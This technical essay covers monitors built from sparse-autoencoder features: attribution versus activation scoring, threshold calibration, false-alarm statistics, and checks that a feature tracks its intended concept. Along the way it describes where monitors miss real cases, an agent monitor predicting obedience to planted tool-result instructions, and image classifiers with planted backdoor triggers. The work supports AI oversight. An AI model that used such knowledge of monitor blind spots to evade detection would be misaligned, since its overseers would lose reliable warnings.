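activation score = *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

attribution score = *g*₁(*z*₁ − *z̄*₁) + … + *g*ₖ(*z*ₖ − *z̄*ₖ)

Here *z* is a feature's reading, *z̄* is its baseline and *w* is a weight that the team fixes in advance. The slope *g* is how fast a chosen output rises with the feature, and the monitor recomputes it for every input. There is no minus sign because the output is a score that rises with the behaviour, not a loss that falls as the behaviour increases.

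An activation-scored monitor measures whether a concept is present, whereas an attribution-scored monitor measures whether the output relies on it. Let the output be A × B, with each latent equal to 0 or 1 and a baseline of 0. In a harmless case with A on and B off, the slope for A is 0, so its attribution is 0. In a real case both are on, so the slope and the attribution are both 1. Scoring latent A by its attribution instead of its activation raises its AUROC from 0.75 to 1.

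Fel and colleagues mention a more realistic case, a model that screens résumés. The model may well represent an applicant's gender without using it to decide. An activation-scored monitor for gender would then react to most applications, whereas an attribution-scored one would estimate how much gender affected each applicant's score.

The advantage depends on the slopes changing from input to input. If the rest of the network is linear, *g* is the same for every input, and the attribution score is an activation score that uses the network's own weights, shifted by a constant. Those weights are still informative. For example, if a linear bird classifier puts no weight on the background, the background's attribution score is correctly zero on every image.

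A feature can also have a large attribution without determining the answer. Suppose the background contributes 3 points to "waterbird". If "waterbird" leads by 5 points, it would still lead by 2 without the background, but if it leads by 1, removing the background would flip the answer. To flag answers that the background determined, a monitor should therefore compare the attribution with the lead.

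Activation scores take very little extra computation, because the network computes the activations anyway and the monitor adds only a few sums for each feature. They are also available before the later layers have run. Attribution scores need an output to explain, then a backward pass from that output to the monitored layer, which takes roughly as much computation as running the layers between them forward. Fel and colleagues note that a forward-mode calculation gives the slope along a single direction without a backward pass. An agent such as the one in CoinRun produces one action at a time, so a monitor could compute the attribution before each action takes effect. A language model may write hundreds of tokens, so the team has to choose between explaining each token as it appears, which takes a lot of computation, and explaining the whole answer once it is finished, which delays the alarm.

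An activation score measures only whether a concept is present, so it will raise false alarms wherever the concept is common and harmless. An attribution score measures only effects on the chosen output, which is a serious drawback for early warning. If a model represents something that doesn't affect its present answer but will affect a later one, the attribution may be near zero while the activation is clearly high.

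Even on the output it covers, attribution can show little or no reliance on the chosen features when the model relies on them heavily, because redundant latents and saturated outputs can mislead it during monitoring as well as selection. Reliance also isn't always bad. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to rely on recognising a harmful request in order to refuse it. A monitor for harmful compliance therefore has to keep the signs of the attributions, to distinguish features that push towards complying from those that push towards refusing. Neither kind of score detects influence through features outside the chosen set.

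Ablation may measure reliance better than attribution when a monitor has a fixed set of features. If the set has 100 latents, a team can remove them all on a given case and rerun only the later layers, which takes about as much compute as the backward pass. This measures the exact effect of removing the set, and it handles redundancy within the set because it removes the redundant latents together. However, ablating the whole set doesn't show which latent was responsible, and removing 100 latents at once may push the activations into a state that the network never normally reaches.

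A sensible monitor would read the activations on every case and run the ablation, which takes more computation, only when at least one activation was far from its baseline. If that happened in 5% of cases, the ablations would add at most about 5% to the computation needed to run the network. This screening should miss little, because removing features that are already close to their baselines usually changes the output little. However, if the output is extremely sensitive to a feature, even a small departure from its baseline can matter. The three studies test neither this monitor nor one that uses attribution scores, so the case for both still rests on how the scores work.

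## How does changing the feature set change the alarm threshold?

A team that changes its monitor's features has to set the alarm threshold again, even if the new features detect the same concept, because each threshold is specific to one score's scale.

To estimate roughly how much the threshold can change, suppose each feature's readings on harmless cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The team standardises the readings by subtracting the average harmless reading and dividing by the standard deviation, so a reading of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The team will accept false alarms on 1% of harmless cases.

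### From one feature to twenty

With one feature, the threshold is 2.33, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average. Now suppose the team has 20 features and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold. If the features vary independently and each keeps the threshold of 2.33, the false-positive rate is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. To get back to 1%, each feature may exceed its threshold on only about 0.05% of harmless cases, which requires a threshold of 3.29. With 100 features, the number that Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept from their attribution rankings, a threshold of 2.33 would give 63% false alarms, and each feature would need 3.72.

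Averaging the features has the opposite effect, because independent variations partly cancel. If *n* standardised features all have correlation *ρ* with each other, their mean has a standard deviation of

√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

For 20 independent features, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the threshold falls to 0.52. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.58 and the threshold is 1.35. A team that wrongly assumed independence would use 0.52 and flag 18% of harmless cases. Features that attribution selects may well be correlated, since they were active on the same prompts and made the same completions more likely, but several hand-labelled features for one concept could be just as correlated.

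The next table shows how many real cases each rule would detect at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the third column, all 20 features rise by one standard deviation in real cases. In the last column, one feature rises by four standard deviations and the others don't change.

| Rule | Threshold | All 20 rise by 1 | One rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 20, independent | 3.29 | 20% | 76% |
| Mean of 20, independent | 0.52 | 98% | 8% |
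| Mean of 20, correlation 0.3 | 1.35 | 27% | 2% |

Averaging works well if the behaviour raises many independent features a little, but badly if it raises only one. A team that changes its features may therefore also need to change how it combines them.

A monitor that reads a conversation token by token, or an agent's work step by step, also has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each chance has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 23% over five independent chances, 40% over ten and 64% over 20. Reading 20 features at each of 100 tokens gives 2,000 chances. If they were all independent, each reading would need a threshold of 4.42 to keep false alarms to 1% of conversations.

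Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so 4.42 would probably be too strict. A better approach is to set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless conversation, using conversations about as long as those the monitor will run on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that some probes trained on short prompts raised too many alarms on long ones.

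### Readings that are mostly zero

The formulas that assume a normal distribution can fail badly for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs and occasionally very high. Suppose a latent is active on 2% of harmless cases, and its readings on those cases are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10. Over all harmless cases, its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 1.99. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the normal formula gives a threshold of 0.2 + 3.09 × 1.99 ≈ 6.35. But about 1.1% of harmless cases exceed 6.35, more than ten times the target rate. Meeting the target requires a threshold of about 30.

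Setting the threshold at a measured quantile avoids this error. The team scores a set of harmless cases and picks the value that only the permitted share exceeds, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Tied scores can make it impossible to match the permitted share exactly. For example, if a latent is active on only 0.5% of harmless cases, its 99% quantile is zero. Flagging readings above zero gives 0.5% false alarms, but flagging readings of zero or more flags every case, so no threshold gives exactly 1%.

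Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used an SAE for GPT-4o with about 512,000 latents. On average, 64 were active at each token, so a typical latent was zero on more than 99.98% of tokens. They used each latent's highest reading in a passage. If the active tokens were scattered at random, an average latent would have about a 1% chance of being active at least once in 100 tokens and a 6% chance in 500. A threshold set on short passages could therefore be much too low for long ones.

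*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) detects images altered to mislead a model that reads both images and text. It selects the 256 latents, out of 32,768, whose activity differs most between altered and clean images. An image's score is the average number of these latents active per image token. The threshold is the 98% quantile of this score on 100 clean images not used in the selection. The paper claims that this ensures a false-positive rate of at most 2%, but that is certain only for those 100 images. If two of them exceed the threshold, the rate on similar new images could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

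### Selecting features and setting the threshold on the same data

Latents that pass a search by chance can look surprisingly good. Suppose that all 12,288 latents in an SAE, the number in Fel and colleagues' X-ray experiment, were pure noise, and a team compared their average readings on 50 real cases and 50 harmless ones. For each latent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

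√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

The largest of 12,288 independent differences would typically be about 3.9 times this, or nearly 0.8. The best latent would then have an AUROC of about 0.71 on those 100 cases, but 0.5 on new ones.

Combining the best latents makes the false signal look stronger. The top 20 would each show a difference of about 0.65, and averaging them would cancel much of the remaining noise. Their mean would have an AUROC of about 0.98 on the cases used to select them but would still be useless on new cases.

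The threshold would also be too low. The search favours latents that happened to have low values on the 50 harmless cases, so the mean of the top 20 would be about −0.32 on those cases instead of 0. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on the same cases would be 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20. It would flag 19% of new harmless cases and 19% of new real cases, because the latents contain no information that distinguishes the two.

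Attribution rankings can go wrong in the same way, which is one reason to test the selected latents by steering, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. With 2 million latents and 35 pairs of completions, as in their first case study, the best latent would average about 0.85 standard deviations above zero even if every latent were pure noise. With five hand-labelled latents that were pure noise, tested on 50 cases of each kind, the best would show a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.57.

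Fitting weights can produce the same illusion even when nobody selects features. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trains probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive. For one model, the probes use 4,096 activations per prompt. The paper warns that such a probe can separate any two groups of prompts that differ in meaning. For comparison, it trains the same kind of probe on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology.

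A team therefore needs three separate sets of cases, one to select features and fit their weights, one to set the threshold, and one to measure the final error rates. The team would learn little about false positives by testing on the cases it used to set the threshold, because it chose the threshold to give the desired rate on those cases. If the team tries several feature sets and keeps the one with the best test results, it has used the test set for selection and needs a new one. Some methods, such as the one in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), limit how many noise latents pass the selection step, but the threshold still needs its own harmless cases.

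Near-duplicates must also stay in the same set. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each factual question and kept all five in the same set. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published dataset also appeared in its training set.

### How many harmless cases it takes

Suppose a team fixes its threshold, runs the monitor on 300 new harmless cases and gets no alarms. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A single alarm among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 harmless cases without an alarm.

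Setting the threshold requires a similar number. If a team uses the highest score among *m* harmless cases as its threshold, it can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most *α* when

*m* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *α*)

Gao uses this formula to show that a 5% limit needs 59 cases and a 1% limit needs 299. The cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will be used on. One of Gao's four experiments monitored an agent working in a web browser and had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly treats this as a failure to set a threshold, not as a false-positive rate of zero.

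Setting the threshold at the highest score also means the monitor will usually miss more real cases than it needs to, because the expected false-positive rate with 299 cases is only about 0.33%. With 473 cases, the team could use the second-highest score and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

A team that changes the features may be able to reuse its existing harmless cases. If it has stored a whole layer's activations on a suitable set of these cases, it can compute the scores for any new set of features from that layer without running the network again. The team should not reuse cases that it used to choose the new features.

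### Comparing a goal set with a shortcut set

A goal monitor may need to raise an alarm when shortcut features are active and goal features are not. The simplest score is the total activity of the shortcut set minus the total activity of the goal set. Suppose there are 95 shortcut latents and 5 goal latents, and each averages 0.2 on harmless cases. The average score on those cases is 19 − 1 = 18, so an alarm threshold of zero could flag most of them just because the shortcut set is larger.

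Standardising each latent brings the average score to zero but doesn't balance the two sets. If all 100 latents vary independently, the 95 shortcut latents account for 95% of the variance in the difference between the sets' totals, and the threshold for 1% false alarms is 23.3. Using the difference between the sets' averages instead reverses the imbalance. The variance becomes 1/95 + 1/5, so the five goal latents account for 95% of it, and the threshold is 1.07.

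To give the sets equal influence, the team can standardise each set's average before subtracting. The difference then has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the two averages on harmless cases. The threshold is 3.29 if *r* is 0 and 2.33 if *r* is 0.5. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end wall appear together, so *r* would probably be positive. If the monitor later runs on harmless cases in which the coin and wall appear independently, a threshold of 2.33 would flag 5% of them.

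Subtraction also gives the same score when both sets are very active and when both are quiet. A rule can distinguish these cases by requiring the shortcut reading to be above one threshold and the goal reading below another. This rule's false-positive rate depends on how often both conditions hold in the same harmless case, so the team has to measure that and can't work it out from the two readings separately. If the shortcut reading is high on 10% of harmless cases and the goal reading is low on 10%, the rule flags 1% of harmless cases when the two conditions are independent, 10% when they always coincide, and none when they never do.

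If a single sparse goal latent is active on only 2% of harmless cases, requiring it to be inactive will usually remove few false alarms. Requiring every latent in a set to be inactive can remove many more. For example, if 20 independent goal latents are each active on 10% of harmless cases, all 20 are inactive on only about 12% of those cases.

But any goal latent that is active for the wrong reason can then suppress a real alarm. For example, a rule that required the "Coin" feature in *Understanding RL Vision* to be inactive could fail to raise an alarm when the agent ran past the coin, because that feature also responded to the display of the agent's speed.

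In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tested logical rules on language models. They defined 23 concepts by hand, such as making a threat or asking for personal information, and trained a classifier to detect them in the activations. Their phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and also telling someone to click a link, telling them to provide something, or discussing personal information. Rules can also require a concept to be absent, but none of the nine rules in the main tests does.

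Rozenfeld and colleagues calibrated the concept thresholds on 50 held-out misuse conversations for each kind of misuse. On harmless conversations written to resemble the misuse, the rules had false-positive rates between 0% and 2%, while a classifier that learned each kind of misuse as a whole averaged 7%. Requiring several narrow concepts together probably helped, but the training data also differed. On two collections of everyday conversations, the rules' false-positive rates were 8.8% and 0.8%, so the rate depends heavily on which harmless conversations a team tests. Long conversations may be more likely to satisfy a rule by accident, because a concept counts as present once it has appeared anywhere in the conversation.

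### When real cases are rare

The rarer bad cases are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad cases and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million cases, it flags 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms real, but the monitor then misses more bad cases. If the scores of harmless and bad cases are normally distributed with the same spread, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.2 would make about half the alarms real and cut the detection rate from 90% to 66%. The false-positive rate would then be about 0.07%, and a team would need to see no alarms in roughly 4,400 harmless cases to confirm that it was that low.

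The same effect appears in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), which checks automated software workflows, rather than activations, for poor practice. One model detects 72.5% of real problems and flags 9.5% of sound cases. On a balanced test set, 88% of its alarms are correct, but only about 46% would be if 10% of cases had a problem. The false-positive rate rose to 14.9% on workflows from outside the benchmark, so the benchmark rates would have overestimated the share of correct alarms there.

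Munigety chose a threshold for the name latents in GPT-2 by minimising cost instead of fixing a false-positive rate. In an imagined customer-service system, a draft reply addressed to the wrong person costs $50 if nobody catches it, and having a person review a correct draft costs $0.42. The expected cost per draft is

*p* × (1 − TPR) × $50 + (1 − *p*) × FPR × $0.42

where *p* is the share of drafts with an error, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. With *p* at 2%, having no monitor costs $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. The best threshold was an activation of 15, which detected 99% of the target cases with almost no false alarms and brought the cost down to $8.96.

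Munigety presents this as a saving of 99.1% over having no monitor, which is a weak baseline at these prices. By the same formula, reviewing every draft would cost about $412. A draft is worth checking whenever its chance of containing an error is above about 0.8%, and the average draft's chance is higher than that.

The more serious problem is that the latents detect which name the model is about to give, not whether a draft is wrongly addressed. The detection rates appear to come from the same kinds of prompts as Munigety's AUROC tests, which didn't test whether the latents detect errors. The dollar figures therefore illustrate the method but give little evidence about what a real monitor would save.

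Munigety also combined the latents with a handwritten check of the sentence, assuming the check would fail on 5% of drafts. Requiring both monitors to flag a draft limited detection to 94%. The latents alone gave the lowest combined penalty for misses and false alarms when between 0.5% and 10% of drafts had errors. When 20% had errors, flagging a draft if either monitor did gave the lowest penalty. Munigety adds that requiring both becomes best when misses are penalized much more heavily than false alarms. That looks backwards, since requiring both can only add misses.

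The latents' false-positive rate rose from 1% on the original kind of prompt to 3% with unfamiliar places and objects, and to 4% when Munigety reworded the sentences. The extra false alarms came from where the threshold was set, because AUROC stayed at 1.00 throughout and some threshold would have separated the two groups almost perfectly in each condition. If 2% of cases were real and the monitor caught them all, the rise from 1% to 4% would cut the share of alarms that were real from 67% to 34%.

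A second check that uses more compute can make a low threshold practical. Kramár, Engels and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts that score above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model classifies the rest. When the language model classified about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

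### Thresholds in published monitors

For a probe with a single threshold, Kramár, Engels and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false positives and misses on validation prompts, with the most weight on false positives from ordinary traffic. The training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and the test set deliberately uses different kinds of prompts. This makes the test more realistic, but the error rates can differ from those the threshold was meant to achieve.

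*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes and fine-tuned classifiers by how many attacks get past each one when all are set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Feature sets can be compared fairly in the same way, because each set gets its own threshold and all of them have the same false-positive rate on the same conversations.

Most studies of feature choice report AUROC instead of alarm thresholds, as Tillman and Mossing do. They selected latents by the difference between class averages, fitted a classifier to them, and varied how many they kept. Keeping about 1,000 worked best, but performance didn't depend much on the number. For detecting harassment, ten latents did about as well as 1,000 when there was plenty of training data. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen the number partly from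 test results, though this matters less if the number makes little difference.

The ten-latent and 1,000-latent monitors would almost certainly need different thresholds, and monitors with similar AUROCs can have different detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. The harassment test set had 373 harmless passages, so even zero false alarms could only have shown that the false-positive rate was below about 0.8%.

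In Gao's results, two monitors with high AUROCs missed many real cases at thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5%. One monitor of high-stakes requests, which combined activations with features of the text, had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected 64% of real cases. Another used an agent's activations, taken just after the agent received a tool result with a planted instruction, to predict whether the agent would obey. It had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts but detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once.

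A threshold can also fail on new tasks. In the same agent experiment, Gao used 100 harmless tasks to set a threshold for another activation monitor, with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate would be below 10%. The monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test tasks, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result at least this bad would occur about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution, so the scores on harmless tasks had almost certainly shifted.

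Choosing features by AUROC may therefore produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory analysis of a monitor that predicts refusals, Gao optimised the probe only for false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, and the measured false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This shows that AUROC can fall while detection at a given threshold improves, but it isn't good evidence for this way of training probes, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at 5% made detection worse.

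No published study seems to have changed only the selection method and reported the resulting thresholds. The image-attack study comes fairly close by comparing a monitor that uses 256 latents with one that uses all of a layer's activations, with both thresholds set for 2% false alarms on clean images. When it set the thresholds on medical images and tested on ordinary photographs, the monitor using all the activations appears to have flagged all 100 clean photographs, while the one using latents flagged 12. The precision and recall it reports for one kind of attack imply these counts. The monitors also scored images differently, so the choice of features may explain only part of the gap. The study picked the latents by activation difference, not by attribution or hand-labelling.

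To test this directly, researchers could select the same number of latents from one SAE by hand, by activation difference and by attribution. They would combine each set in the same way and set each threshold on the same harmless cases. They would then report the thresholds and, on new cases, each set's false-positive rate and the share of real cases it detected. Because the raw thresholds would depend on the scale of each score, the useful comparison would be detection at equal false-positive rates.

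## How can one check that a discovered set tracks the intended concept?

A latent can top an attribution ranking without representing the behaviour a team wants to monitor. The latent that ranked first in both OpenAI case studies, and steered the models most strongly, may be an example. The words closest to its direction included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as long political arguments, and described the text that models wrote when it was turned up as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

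The steering results don't show whether this latent represents misalignment or an inflammatory style that makes misaligned answers more likely. If it represents the style, a monitor built on it would probably flag an angry but accurate newspaper column and miss dangerous medical advice in a calm tone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how strongly it activates on either kind of text, and they don't claim that it detects misalignment. Other latents near the top of the first ranking were closest to words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". These words seem more closely related to misalignment, but a latent's closeness to a word is weak evidence of what activates it.

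### Testing labels on new examples

One can test a feature's label by using it to predict when the feature will be active. A feature labelled "coin", for example, should be active when a coin is visible and inactive when it isn't. One person or language model writes the label from some examples, and another, who sees only the label, predicts which new examples activate the feature. Neither should know how the team found the feature or what they hope it means. It also helps to mix in random features, because the labels carry little information if a labeller finds deception in random features about as often as in the chosen ones.

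The new examples need to include weak activations. Suppose the label "buzzsaw" fits 95% of examples in the strongest quarter of a feature's activations, but only 60%, 25% and 10% in the other three quarters. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would think the label was almost perfect, but it fits less than half of the examples overall. If all these activations exceed the alarm threshold, something other than a buzzsaw causes most of the alarms.

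*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a careful version of this test. For each SAE, it takes the 100 latents that do the most damage when ablated and 100 random active ones. Two language models write one-sentence descriptions of each latent from examples of both strong and weak activation, and each model then tests the other's descriptions on different articles. Some of the inactive examples are deliberately hard because they activate another latent with a similar direction, which helps catch labels that are too broad. For example, the label "animals" on a latent for dogs would score well if the inactive examples were random text, but badly if they were about cats.

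*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a finer test, in which documents are sorted into bins by how strongly they activate a latent and a language model predicts each document's bin from the latent's description alone. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins over 50 documents. The same model writes and tests the descriptions, so it could score well partly by interpreting its own wording in the same unusual way both times.

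These tests rule out labels that don't fit their features, but they don't show that a label is the concept the team wanted. For example, "inflammatory rhetoric" might pass easily as a label for OpenAI's latent.

### Fingers and sticking plasters

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, ran a similar check on image features. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five most important neurons from the last hidden layer of a classifier. A neuron's importance was its average activation multiplied by its weight for the class. Because the final layer is linear, this product is an attribution score with a baseline of zero.

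Five online workers then judged each of the 1,160 pairings of a neuron with a class. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and versions of those images altered to activate it more. They decided whether the neuron responded to part of the object (a core feature) or to something separate (a spurious feature). For 160 pairings, the majority judged the feature spurious, such as fingers for sticking plasters and food for plates.

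To see whether these judgements held for more images, Singla and Feizi took, for each spurious neuron, the 65 images from the class with the highest activations. They showed workers the five images from this set that activated the neuron most and the five that activated it least, and asked whether the highlighted regions had the same content. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers said they did.

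This is good evidence that five examples were enough to recognise what the neurons responded to in the images that activated them most. But 65 images are only about 5% of a class, so even the lowest-ranked of them activated the neuron strongly. The check also did not cover images from other classes or any of the 1,000 core features, so it could have missed a core feature that also responded to the background.

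In a separate test of reliance, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and ran a different, standard classifier on the images. Noise over the fingers cut its accuracy on sticking plasters by 41.5 percentage points (27 of the 65 images). For drakes (male ducks), noise over any spurious region, such as water, cut accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any core region cut it by at most 4.6 points. The highlighting is approximate, so some of the noise over the fingers may also have covered the plaster.

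The method has two gaps that also matter for monitors. Spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth most important neurons than among the first three, so inspecting more neurons would probably have revealed more of them. The paper also acknowledges that people can't see a cue such as gender in a highlighted region.

### Changing the concept and the confounder separately

A wrong label can fit ordinary examples because the concept and its confounder (another property that usually accompanies it) occur together. Pairs of examples that differ in only one of the two can separate them. In CoinRun, a researcher could take a frame that shows the coin and the end wall, then remove only the coin in one copy and only the wall in another. If the feature tracks the coin, its reading should fall in the first copy and barely change in the second.

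This test needs to be run both with and without the confounder. The activation of a feature for "coin beside a wall" would fall when the coin was removed from the end of a level, so the feature would pass the test with the confounder present. But it would be inactive when the coin was in the middle of a level, where it matters most for monitoring the goal.

The four combinations fit in a table. The counts below are invented, for a set of features labelled "Coin" on 1,000 frames.

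| | Wall visible | No wall visible |
|---|---|---|
| Coin visible | Active in 475 of 480 | Active in 2 of 20 |
| No coin visible | Active in 18 of 20 | Active in 5 of 480 |

The set detects the wall rather than the coin it is named for. It looks accurate overall, since it is active in 95.4% of frames with a coin and 4.6% of frames without one. But of the 40 frames where only the coin or only the wall is visible, it is right about the coin in only four. Adding a coin raises the share of active frames by about 9 percentage points, whether or not the wall is there, while adding the wall raises it by about 89 points. The set's accuracy would drop to about 54% if all four combinations of coin and wall were equally common.

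Mixed cases are rare in training data almost by definition, so a team usually has to create them. Twenty cases per cell are enough to expose a failure this large, but estimating a rate near 90% to within five points takes about 140.

For OpenAI's latent, the two properties would be misalignment and tone. The team would need both misaligned and harmless answers, each in calm and inflammatory versions. A misalignment feature should respond to the content of the answer in either tone.

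*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests 100 latents that seemed to detect reasoning. It inserts a few of the words or phrases that most activate each latent into texts that contain no reasoning. If the latent's average activation rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the paper classifies it as driven by those words. If the activation rises by less than 0.2 standard deviations, or the rise isn't statistically significant, the paper classifies the latent as dependent on context.

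The paper tries eight ways of inserting the words and uses the one with the largest effect. This selection could exaggerate the problem, but with 500 texts in each condition, chance alone would seldom produce a rise of 0.2 even in eight attempts. The larger limitation is that even if a latent doesn't respond to the inserted words, it may respond to something else that accompanies reasoning, such as a formal style, so passing the test doesn't establish that it detects reasoning.

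### Comparing with random features

Ablation and steering show whether the chosen features affect behaviour, but almost any large disturbance to a network changes its output somewhat, so the effect needs a baseline for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing marked the typical range of effects from steering with random latents, and many of their attribution-selected latents fell outside it. If such a range covers 95% of random latents, about five of every 100 useless latents will fall outside it by chance, so one latent outside the range is much weaker evidence than many.

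A team can compare the effect of removing the whole set with the effects of removing 99 random sets of the same size. If the chosen set is no different from a random one, it has a 1% chance of having the largest effect. The random features should be active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Most SAE latents are zero on most inputs, and removing a latent that is already zero does nothing, so the chosen set could have a larger effect than unmatched random sets just because its features are active more often.

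The team should also measure behaviours that aren't supposed to change, because a feature that makes a model incoherent might reduce its lies without having anything to do with lying. The buzzsaw feature in *Understanding RL Vision* did well on this test, because erasing it greatly increased losses to buzzsaws but hardly changed other failures.

This test rules out the possibility that any similar disturbance would have had the same effect. It doesn't establish what a feature means, and the provocative latent did better on it than any other latent in either list. A feature that fails the test can still be used in a monitor that only measures presence.

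### Another seed, another dictionary

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second run can produce a different dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper on this problem, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

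A team can first repeat the selection with the same dictionary and new examples. Two random lists of 100 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so a large overlap shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the particular examples. Both lists can still share a confounder.

With a new dictionary, the team can repeat the whole selection and compare the two monitors' scores on the same new cases. If the scores agree, the result probably doesn't depend on how one dictionary divides the activations. If they disagree, at least one monitor is tracking something other than the intended concept, or tracking it badly. This comparison is more useful than matching latents by their directions, because one dictionary may have a single latent for coins where another has separate latents for coins on grass and coins on sand. Latents can't be matched by index number,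 because latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 500 in the other.

Agreement between the two searches doesn't prove that the label is right, because two dictionaries trained on the same network could both have good latents for the end wall, and both searches could return them.

### What a false-discovery guarantee certifies

When a team searches a large dictionary, some latents will match the labels by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* limits these false discoveries by giving each latent an artificial copy called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents, but a random process generates them without using the labels. The paper applies the method to film reviews:

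1. Run Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences, each labelled positive or negative. From the 32,768 latents at one layer, keep the 512 with the highest average activity.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512.
3. Fit one classifier to all 1,024 columns of readings, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. Give each latent a score *W*, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
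5. Find the smallest threshold *t* that satisfies the condition below, and keep the latents with *W* of at least *t*.

(1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of latents with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to get a smaller weight than its knockoff as a larger one. The number of latents with scores far below zero therefore estimates how many useless ones score equally far above it. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The condition implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

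The 10% target refers to the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of the procedure. The share in any one run can be higher, so the paper goes too far when it suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs behave like the real latents. The paper generates the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which poorly describes readings that are often exactly zero. For example, one of the three highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs.

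Even if the guarantee held exactly, it would show only that most of the selected latents carry information about the label that the other latents don't. If documentaries got better reviews, a latent for documentaries would be correctly selected. A latent for open water would also be correctly selected in Waterbirds. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't show what a latent represents or whether it has a causal effect.

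Its conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow either. A latent can miss the threshold because another latent carries the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few. The paper also describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading, although under the method's assumptions useless latents should score below zero about as often as above it. The paper reports 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences, which doesn't show how well the selected latents would work on new reviews.

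### Networks with planted triggers

Researchers can evaluate these tests on a network in which they have planted a flaw. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the classifier label it "bullfrog", and a fork made it label the picture "cicada". When the trigger was a patch pasted into the image, the researchers knew which pixels were responsible, so they could check whether attribution found them.

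One study tested 16 methods that attribute a network's decision to pixels, using 100 images that contained a trigger patch. It measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's true location, with a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion is in effect ablation applied to the input, so the result supports checking attribution scores by ablation.

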